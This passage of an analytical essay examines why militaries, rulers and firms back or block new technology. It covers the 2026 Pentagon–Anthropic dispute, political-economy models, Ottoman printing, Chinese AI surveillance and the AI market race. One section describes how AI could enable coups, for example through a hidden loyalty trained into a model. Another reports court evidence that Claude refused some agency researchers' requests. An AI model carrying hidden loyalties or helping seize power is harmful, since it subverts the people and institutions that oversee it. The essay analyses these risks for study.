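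That lesson is too strong. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, points out that Sims had help inside the Navy. Rear Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington in 1901. Sea History (2003) credits Sims with later getting the Navy to adopt promotion by merit, the sort of change Rosen thinks makes a reform last. Posen's theory explains the president's part well, but Posen expects a foreign threat to prompt such intervention, and in this case the persistence of Sims, then a lieutenant, prompted it.

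### Money and reorganisation

Even a willing force may be unable to adopt a new technology. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) proposes adoption-capacity theory, which explains the spread of an innovation by how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. When the main obstacle is money, the innovation spreads to rich states and tends to strengthen those that are already powerful. When the main obstacle is reorganisation, old and successful forces may struggle to adopt it, which gives newcomers an opportunity.

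Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organizational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs almost nothing, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it. Newer groups such as Hezbollah did, because they had fewer habits to unlearn. States that cannot adopt a technology can find an ally, look for a countermeasure or stay out of the contest. The Dupuy Institute, which continues the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, lists similar conditions for absorbing new weapons, including suitable leadership and good coordination between a country's economy, scientists and armed forces.

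AI is cheap by military standards. The US Defense Department's 2025 agreement with the AI company Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while its newest type of aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion. Commercial firms have already paid to develop the models. Reorganising to use AI is harder, and the difficulty depends on the use. An assistant that drafts memos fits into an existing office, but a system that plans an attack in minutes does the work of a whole staff section, whose officers might react as the Bureau of Ordnance did. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts quick adoption of office tools and slow adoption of anything that changes who commands. The theory may also imply that a younger force would adopt AI more easily than the American one, although the US armed forces' long record of reform makes that uncertain.

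### Military AI in the United States and China

Civilian leaders have led the military's adoption of AI in the United States. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that called for a force that puts AI first and for commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. A month earlier the department had opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its roughly three million personnel. The Army has also created a specialist career field for AI officers. On Rosen's argument, the career field is the most important of these steps to watch, and it could be judged by how many of its officers have become generals in fifteen years.

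China's leaders expect what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, logistics and command. They have made it a goal for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), alongside mechanisation and digital networks, and displayed drones, robotic vehicles and unmanned submarines at a parade in September 2025. Reuters reported the following month that a state arms maker had unveiled a military vehicle that uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But parades and product launches are weak evidence of what units can use. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese defence journals, found that many experts worried that the PLA lacked good data and networks, and that AI systems were not yet trustworthy enough for war.

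American officers have similar doubts. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed colleagues at two war colleges and reported in 2023 that their trust in AI weapons was far from automatic and depended on how much humans supervised them. Some officers would support adopting such weapons without trusting them, which is what one would expect, on Dafoe's argument, from people who think a rival will go ahead anyway. The sample was small, and the survey is older than the models now in use.

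Commanders want weapons they can direct because they answer for what their units do and plan on each unit carrying out its part. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's own chlorine back over its troops. Armies later used more gas, mostly in shells that they could aim. American policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the armed forces' assurance that humans make the final decisions, but this is the military's own account and does not specify how much time or information those humans have.

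### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who directs a military AI system went to court. The facts here come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the models and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

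In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

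The department held that elected leaders and the law set the limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add its own. Joel Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He writes that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

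Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by hostile actors. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

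Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, announced its own deal with the department. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close", but on 5 March Hegseth's officials ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days.

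There were two lawsuits because two laws were involved. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

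The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions it considered necessary and contractually authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), thought that this law also required malice.

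The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the operation. On free speech, the appeals court held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

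As of late November 2026, Lin's injunction still blocked one designation, but the department could exclude Anthropic under the other. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic claims billions of dollars in lost business but raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November.

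### Does military support depend on control?

The department's conduct suggests that it wanted Claude only on its own terms. Hegseth thought highly of the product but was ready either to compel Anthropic to supply it or to drop it. Excluding Claude from military contractors' systems fits the same motive, since contractor software that uses Claude could bring Anthropic's limits on its use with it. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer spoke at the appeal hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

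The department's wish for control does not explain everything it did. It could have cancelled the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition. Forbidding a uniform maker to use Claude for payroll would not give commanders any more control over weapons. That part of the campaign looks like punishment, as Lin read it, or like a warning to other suppliers.

It is also unclear how much Hegseth would have given up for control. He had other vendors, so he gave up little. A better test came in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it within weeks. By then Lin had provisionally blocked one of the designations, and Anthropic was offering the model for defensive work that its two prohibitions did not cover. The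 episode therefore suggests, but does not prove, that armed forces will give up some control to get a scarce capability, as we would expect from the selection argument.

Nor did the armed forces all agree. According to the Washington court's opinion, former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed a brief for Anthropic, though retired officers may not think like serving ones. The pressure for unrestricted AI came from civilian political leaders, including Hegseth and Michael, much as Posen would expect.

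The two sides also meant different things by "control". The department feared that a model would refuse an order in the middle of an operation, while Anthropic feared that one would obey and kill the wrong people. An officer has reason to worry about both, but the department went on buying opaque models from other companies, and its strategy accepts imperfect alignment in order to move faster. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the department will resist AI if the supplier keeps a say in how it is used. It is much weaker evidence that the department would refuse a powerful system because nobody could be sure of directing it, which is the kind of restraint that would matter most with advanced AI.

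## Why rulers back or block a technology that affects their hold on power

An invention that makes a country richer and better armed may also make it easier for someone at home to replace its ruler. Whether the ruler backs it then depends on whether foreign or domestic rivals seem the greater threat.

### The political replacement effect

Some nineteenth-century governments resisted railways and factories that would have raised their tax income. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2000, final version published 2006), Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the political replacement effect, which is rulers' reluctance to allow an innovation that makes them more likely to lose office.

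To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a country produces 100. Its ruler takes a fixed share in tax and gets nothing once he loses office. An innovation would raise output to 130 but cut his chance of staying in power from 90 to 60 per cent. His expected tax revenue is proportional to output multiplied by his chance of staying in power, which is 90 if he blocks the innovation and 78 if he allows it. He therefore blocks it, although it would have made the country 30 per cent richer.

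The ruler in this example would allow the innovation if it raised output above 150, even though it would weaken his hold on office. So the model supports only the weak version of the relative-advantage claim, because a ruler will give up some security for enough income.

The citizens could promise to pay the ruler for taking the risk, since the extra 30 is more than he stands to lose. But if he lost power, he couldn't make them keep the promise, so he has no reason to believe it.

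Innovation can weaken a ruler in several ways. It may enrich people who want power, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make his enemies harder to find. If he has 60 battalions and knows that trouble comes from only 3 of his 12 provinces, he can put 20 in each of those three. If new industries change who is angry and where, he no longer knows where trouble will start and has to spread the battalions out, 5 to a province. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to the country as it is, but his survival is weak evidence that he could manage a different one.

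### Why very secure and very insecure rulers both allow change

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that citizens replace a ruler whenever a newcomer would leave them better off, even after the cost of the upheaval. That cost is random, but it gives the incumbent an average advantage of μ if he innovates and γμ if he does not. γ is at least 1, and a high γ means that innovation destroys much of his advantage. Innovation multiplies output by α.

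A ruler who innovates stays with probability ½ + μ. A ruler who blocks stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The last term is there because a newcomer always innovates, so citizens who keep the old ruler give up that growth. Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The ruler innovates if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

With α = 1.3, γ = 7 and μ = 0.1, the chances of staying are 60 and 90 per cent, as in the example above. The table changes only μ, the ruler's advantage over challengers:

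| μ | Chance of staying if he allows it | Value | Chance of staying if he blocks it | Value | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 65 | 20% | 20 | Allow |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78 | 90% | 90 | Block |
| 0.2 | 70% | 91 | 100% | 100 | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 104 | 100% | 100 | Allow |
| 0.5 | 100% | 130 | 100% | 100 | Allow |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals has to innovate, because citizens will throw him out for holding the country back. A ruler whom nobody can remove also innovates, because he will still be in power to collect the extra tax. A ruler between these extremes has the most to fear from change, because he is safe only as long as nothing changes.

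A ruler also has more reason to block an innovation when holding office brings him more income. Suppose he also draws an income of 50 from estates that he holds only while in power, and that the innovation does not change this income. In the row where μ is 0.3, allowing the innovation is now worth 0.8 × 180 = 144 and blocking it is worth 150, so he blocks it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that limits on what rulers can take from office make them more willing to accept new technology. A better-educated workforce also makes them more willing, because it raises the gains from industry.

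### How a foreign threat changes the choice

The ruler in the earlier example blocked the innovation because his expected payoff was 90 from blocking it and 78 from allowing it. Suppose a hostile neighbour cuts his chance of staying in power without the innovation to 50 per cent, while his chance with it remains 60 per cent. His expected payoff from blocking then falls to 50, and he does better by allowing the innovation, which still yields 78.

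That version overstates the ruler's chances, since an invader may also defeat a modernised country. In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, the threat can lower his chances either way, but it lowers them more if he blocks the innovation. Suppose the country would hold off the invader 50 per cent of the time without the innovation and 65 per cent with it. Once his rivals at home are also counted, his chance of staying in power is 45 per cent if he blocks it and 39 per cent if he allows it. His expected payoff is still higher if he allows it, at 50.7 against 45, because there is more to tax if he survives. A foreign threat can therefore persuade a ruler to accept an innovation even though it makes him more likely to lose office.

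Russia is their clearest case. Under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855), officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move about. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, turned down railways partly because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and reformed the courts. Industry grew quickly, and so did the industrial working class, which took part in the 1905 revolution, so the officials' fears had some basis.

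Nicholas was less hostile to railways than this suggests. He approved a short line near St Petersburg that opened in 1837, and he backed the much longer line to Moscow, finished in 1851, against the advice of several ministers. The change after the war also came under a new tsar, so it is harder to attribute it to the defeat alone.

Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His successors began promoting industry only after the revolution of 1848. Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade, but after the American warships came, they industrialised the country under close state supervision.

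Acemoglu and Robinson attribute industrialisation in countries without such a shock to the political position of their elites. British landowners controlled the House of Lords and extended the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Industry reduced the value of their land, but they kept political power for decades and did not try to stop industrialisation. This is Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence that elites care more about losing power than about losing income. In Prussia, the landowning nobles opposed factories in the east until they formed an alliance with industrialists and secured a strong position in the new German state. American politicians had no such protection and had to compete for votes, so on this account they could not risk blocking growth.

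These cases fit the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose the values of μ and γ after they knew which countries had industrialised. The Ottoman sultans, for example, look firmly entrenched, which should have made them welcome change. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the sultans were secure only if nothing changed, and that they were less secure than they looked, since opponents deposed several of them. Selim III began military and fiscal reforms in 1792, and soldiers and religious authorities removed him in 1807. Both answers are reasonable, but a theory is hard to disprove if it allows the same ruler to be classed as either secure or insecure. Acemoglu and Robinson call for numerical measures of political competition.

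### Ottoman guns and printing

A fairer test compares how the same rulers treated different technologies. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s. Within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them, and by the mid-sixteenth century most carried them. Printing with movable type also reached Istanbul quickly. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press there in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But nobody officially printed in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish used, until Sultan Ahmed III licensed the printer İbrahim Müteferrika in the 1720s. The first book he printed came out in 1729, almost three centuries after Gutenberg's invention.

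Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the contrast by each technology's effect on the groups that helped the sultan collect taxes. People paid more readily if they thought he had a right to rule. Religious scholars told them he did, and had this influence because they taught in person and students learned texts from them aloud. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars.

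With invented numbers, suppose the country's surplus is 100 and the sultan collects 20 per cent of it. Printing raises the surplus to 110, but his share falls to 17 per cent as the scholars lose influence, so he gets 18.7 instead of 20. Guns also raise the surplus to 110, through conquest, and make tax collectors harder to refuse. If his share rises to 22 per cent, he gets 24.2. *Guns and Books* (2009), an earlier version of the argument by the same economists, also includes the danger of revolt. The sultan has to pay scholars or soldiers at least as much as they could expect to gain by turning on him, so a technology that helps rebels raises the amount he must pay.

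The sultans also tried to stop ordinary subjects from owning guns, with limited success, and armed former soldiers joined uprisings in Anatolia in the late sixteenth century. Restricting printing by alphabet was practical because an official can recognise a forbidden alphabet much more easily than a forbidden argument.

European kings had less to lose from the press. The Church had already lost much of its power to make a king seem legitimate, universities had broken its hold on book production, and a printer expelled by one ruler could work for another. By 1480 more than 110 presses were operating in western Europe. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottoman sultan's position changed similarly before the 1720s. A few families had come to dominate the senior religious posts, which damaged the scholars' standing, while local notables had become important as tax collectors and go-betweens.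 The sultan therefore needed the scholars less and could weaken them at less risk.

Historians dispute several parts of this account. The best-known evidence is a decree of 1485, renewed in 1515, that supposedly punished printing with death, but nobody has produced its text. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to early modern Europe and finds that nineteenth-century Ottomans and later historians picked it up from there. Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decree is doubtful, but they still infer that there was some severe restriction, because Müteferrika needed permission to print and the Arabic-script printed books found in the empire before his time all came from abroad.

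Religious scholars may not have opposed the press either. Başaran (2023) shows in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* that three Islamic judges checked the accuracy of Müteferrika's books, that senior judges revived the press after his death, and that a professor at a religious college ran its successor from 1797. Her evidence starts in the 1720s, when on the economists' account the scholars already mattered less to the sultan, so it doesn't show what scholars wanted in 1500. The chief religious authority ruled in favour of the press, but his ruling excluded books on Islamic law and theology, the subjects on which the scholars' authority rested.

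A simpler explanation for the Ottomans' delay in adopting the printing press is that few people wanted printed books. Literacy may have been only 2 or 3 per cent even around 1800, and Ottoman presses published just 33 books in the whole eighteenth century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, regards Müteferrika's press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it. Coşgel and colleagues instead blame the slow start on the state's monopoly and its ban on religious titles, and point out that the industry grew quickly once the state relaxed its rules in the nineteenth century. But if demand was low in 1500, the sultan lost little by refusing the press, and the delay is weak evidence that he feared it. The Ottomans did adopt firearms sooner, but that may have been as much because delay would have hurt them immediately in war as because of any calculation about legitimacy.

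### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Acemoglu and Robinson note that rulers will always adopt a technology that makes them safer and their country richer. A ruler may even accept a small economic loss for greater security. If surveillance equipment raises his chance of staying in office from 90 to 95 per cent, he should buy it even if output falls from 100 to 96.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for this kind of support in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these by place and date with nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

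Local security agencies bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had acquired more of this AI later hired fewer police and shifted their staff towards skilled desk jobs.

Places with unrest may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as growing faster, so the researchers also used the weather. It affects whether people gather in the streets but has little to do with a police department's plans. Unrest predicted from the weather led to similar purchases. Weather that usually encourages unrest also had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. AI that agencies had bought for other purposes did not reduce the weather's effect, which suggests that policing made the difference and not local wealth.

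The companies gained as well. Two years after its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, including commercial ones, than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A likely reason is that police work gives a company money and large amounts of data, which it can use to build other products. Companies without such contracts did not seem to suffer. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other if the technology helps the ruler stay in power and his purchases lead to advances elsewhere.

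This is better evidence for the relative-advantage claim than the nineteenth-century cases, because the researchers could name the rival (local protesters) and check for the AI purchases that should follow protests. But public hospitals, schools and banks in China also bought AI, which doesn't fit the strong version of the claim. The researchers don't say that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and they infer the political motive from the timing of contracts. News reports are also an imperfect count of protests. If surveillance discourages people from talking to reporters, recorded unrest will fall more than actual unrest. Facial recognition is a narrow tool that the police direct, so the result may not carry over to advanced AI.

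### Chatbots on conditions

A chatbot can also undermine a ruler, because people can ask it about politics in private and it composes its own answers. The Chinese government allows chatbots but controls their output. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Services able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies and universities that build generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

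The Chinese government took some care not to stifle the industry. An April 2023 draft of its AI rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final rules require only effective measures to improve its accuracy. A 2024 technical standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A company therefore can't comply by building a system that avoids politics altogether.

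This is the Ottoman study's middle option between free use and a ban, in which the ruler takes most of the economic gain and forbids the uses that threaten him. Rules alone do not show that a ruler is protecting his power. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, when it posed no apparent threat to the government's hold on office. The political content of the Chinese rules is better evidence of that motive. Elected leaders also care what chatbots say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but the order does not restrict what the public may use.

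The Chinese conditions may not hold for long, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. A skilled user can remove much of the political training and run the model privately. The government would have reason to restrict these downloads if its main fear were what citizens might read. So far it has mostly not done so, which suggests that it values the industry more or thinks few people will take the trouble.

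### If rulers no longer need their citizens

Police cameras help a ruler watch people he still depends on, whereas advanced AI might do those people's work, including that of soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or break into networks. Their remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, inspecting models for hidden loyalties, and making sure no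 single person controls access to the most capable systems.

Whether a sitting ruler gains from advanced AI depends on who commands it. If it obeys him, it may raise his chance of staying in power from 90 to 98 per cent, and he would want it even without any economic growth. If the head of the AI programme could turn it against him, as Katzke and Futerman warned, he is in the same position as the ruler who blocked the innovation. The replacement effect therefore predicts that rulers will support advanced AI most where they or their allies control it. It also gives a ruler who is not planning a coup a selfish reason to adopt the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors want.

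One objection is that AI can replace soldiers, police and officials only once it runs weapons, police forces and ministries, and armed forces are slow to hand over command. Another is that several companies now build models of similar strength, so loyal officials could use AI to expose a plot. A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, but the Defense Department quickly made a deal with OpenAI, which suggests that one company's refusal is a weak barrier.

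A government might also neglect its citizens without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to educate or please the people they would otherwise tax. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government spends 10 on schools and collects 15 more in tax because schooling makes workers more productive. If AI did most of the work and the schools brought in only 4, a government that cared only about revenue would close them.

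The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears from the 1970s, when governments began to keep much more of the oil money. If they are right, the danger from AI depends on whether its profits go to the state, a few companies or a wide public. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most no longer work, yet governments court them because they vote, so people who produce little can keep their influence as long as elections are real.

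In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that elections would remain meaningful. In their view, states serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and voting works as well as it does because of that need. AI could remove the need one job at a time, without anyone planning it. States and companies that insisted on keeping people in charge would fall behind those that didn't, much as Dafoe's holdouts lose to neighbours with better weapons. Rulers could lose control too, since a president who depends on AI for intelligence, advice and administration may sign decisions that he can no longer judge.

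A critic could answer that AI which obeys its users would also help ordinary people organise, understand policy and notice what was happening, and that voters would have time to object because the process is gradual. Kulveit and his co-authors think this underrates competition, since each AI could serve its owner faithfully while competition between the owners still led to a result that none of them wanted.

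For now, governments depend heavily on workers. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and much of that came from wages. A government that relies on these taxes would lose a lot of revenue if AI replaced workers quickly, so it has reason to protect jobs or tax the companies that profit. Citizens could use this period to secure a legal claim on AI income, although a later government that no longer needed them could cancel that claim more easily.

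## When a company invests in AI, delays it or asks for limits

An established company faces much the same choice as the ruler who lived off his country's taxes. A new technology may raise its income, but it may also destroy its existing business. Economists have found two opposing incentives in this situation.

### Replacing profits and protecting them

Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns 100 a year, and a new technology would raise its profit to 130. The technology is worth only 30 a year to the company, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer that could take over the same market would gain the full 130, because it earns nothing there now. Arrow described this effect in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) and concluded that a secure monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive firm.

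In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the incumbent's position is secure. For example, an incumbent might earn 130 if it gets a technology first. If it does not, a rival will, leaving the incumbent with 50 and the rival with 40. Being first is then worth 80 to the incumbent but only 40 to the rival, so the incumbent can outbid the rival. This is because two sellers competing on price earn less in total (90) than a single seller (130). Investing to stop a rival from getting a technology first is called pre-emption.

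An incumbent may spend heavily to acquire a technology before a rival does, then leave it unused. If the new product were no better than the old one, the incumbent would earn 100 with or without it, but would still pay up to 50 a year to keep the technology from the rival.

The incumbent in this example cares only about its own profit, even though pre-emption looks like concern for relative gains. In Grieco's terms its k is zero, and it would let a rival gain more if it earned enough from the arrangement. Google does something similar with Anthropic, its competitor in selling AI models. It supplies Anthropic with chips and owned about 14 per cent of the company in early 2025, according to court filings that the New York Times obtained. A company that wanted above all to stay ahead would have had reason not to supply or invest in a rival.

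### Uncertainty and close rivals

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends most is certain to get the technology. Jennifer Reinganum objected, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), that nobody knows when research will succeed. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its 100 and the challenger earns nothing, so the challenger has more reason to hurry.

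In a simplified version of her argument, *q* is the chance that a rival will get the technology if the incumbent does not. In the example above, being first is worth 30 + 50*q* to the incumbent. If the technology is so good that the winner takes the whole market and the loser keeps nothing, the value becomes 30 + 100*q*.

| | Loser keeps part of the market | Winner takes the whole market |
| --- | --- | --- |
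| Incumbent, *q* = 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Incumbent, *q* = 20% | 40 | 50 |
| Incumbent, *q* = 50% | 55 | 80 |
| Incumbent, *q* = 100% | 80 | 130 |
| Rival | 40 | 130 |

If the technology is a modest improvement, the incumbent has more reason to invest than the rival once *q* passes 20 per cent. If it takes the whole market, the incumbent never has more reason to invest than the rival, and has equal reason only if the threat is certain. Advanced AI would probably be closer to the second case, so Reinganum's argument implies that newcomers will push hardest at first and that established companies will follow as the threat becomes obvious.

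Arrow's result has exceptions even without a threat. He considered cheaper ways to make an existing product. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, if a new product is better than the old one, a monopolist that can sell both may gain more from it than a newcomer that has to compete against the old one.

Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors note in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in some models, companies that fall even slightly behind drop out because they know the leader can outpace anything they do. The leader can then act as a monopolist. But a company that is behind has a reason to continue if it can jump past the leader before the leader responds.

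Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, explain how the effect of competition on innovation depends on the gap between companies. Suppose two level companies earn 40 each, while a company that gets a step ahead earns 90 and leaves its rival with nothing. Getting ahead is worth 50 and catching up is worth 40. If stronger competition cuts the profits of level companies to 10 each, getting ahead becomes worth 80, but catching up is worth only 10. Stronger competition therefore encourages level companies to innovate and discourages those that trail. Overall, innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U.

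Aghion and colleagues found this curve among British companies, using patents to measure innovation. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the exercise with American data and found a mildly negative relationship, so the curve may not hold everywhere. Griffith and Van Reenen review the many studies that followed in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. The mechanism behind the curve is more useful for understanding AI than the curve itself. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and companies that close together gain the most from a small step forward and lose the most if a rival takes it.

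### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The company announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public. Two engineers who had built Google's early chatbots left that year to found Character.AI. OpenAI, which had no search business to lose, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

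Arrow's theory may explain Google's delay. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, more than half of its revenue. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Chatbots also cost more to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

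CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company must move more cautiously than a small start-up because people trust Google's answers and chatbots make things up. This reason is also self-interested, but it is about protecting Google's reputation rather than its advertising.

Google's conduct after ChatGPT's release helps a little to distinguish these explanations. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Chatbots had not become much more reliable in those ten weeks, but Google's estimate of *q* must have risen sharply, which supports pre-emption.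 However, OpenAI had also shown that the public would tolerate errors, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation, so the timing doesn't prove that pre-emption was the reason.

Google also did things that a company intent on pre-empting its rivals would have avoided. It published the Transformer paper, which OpenAI then built on. It patented the design but is not known to have used the patent to stop anyone. Perhaps its managers thought in 2017 that *q* was close to zero, or that openness would attract the best researchers.

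### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Many of these policies take competitors' actions into account.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. From the start, the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. By October 2024, it also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

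In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to a company stating the relative-advantage claim itself, because Anthropic promises restraint only where it would not lose the lead by it. Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead if the leading companies stay within a few months of each other.

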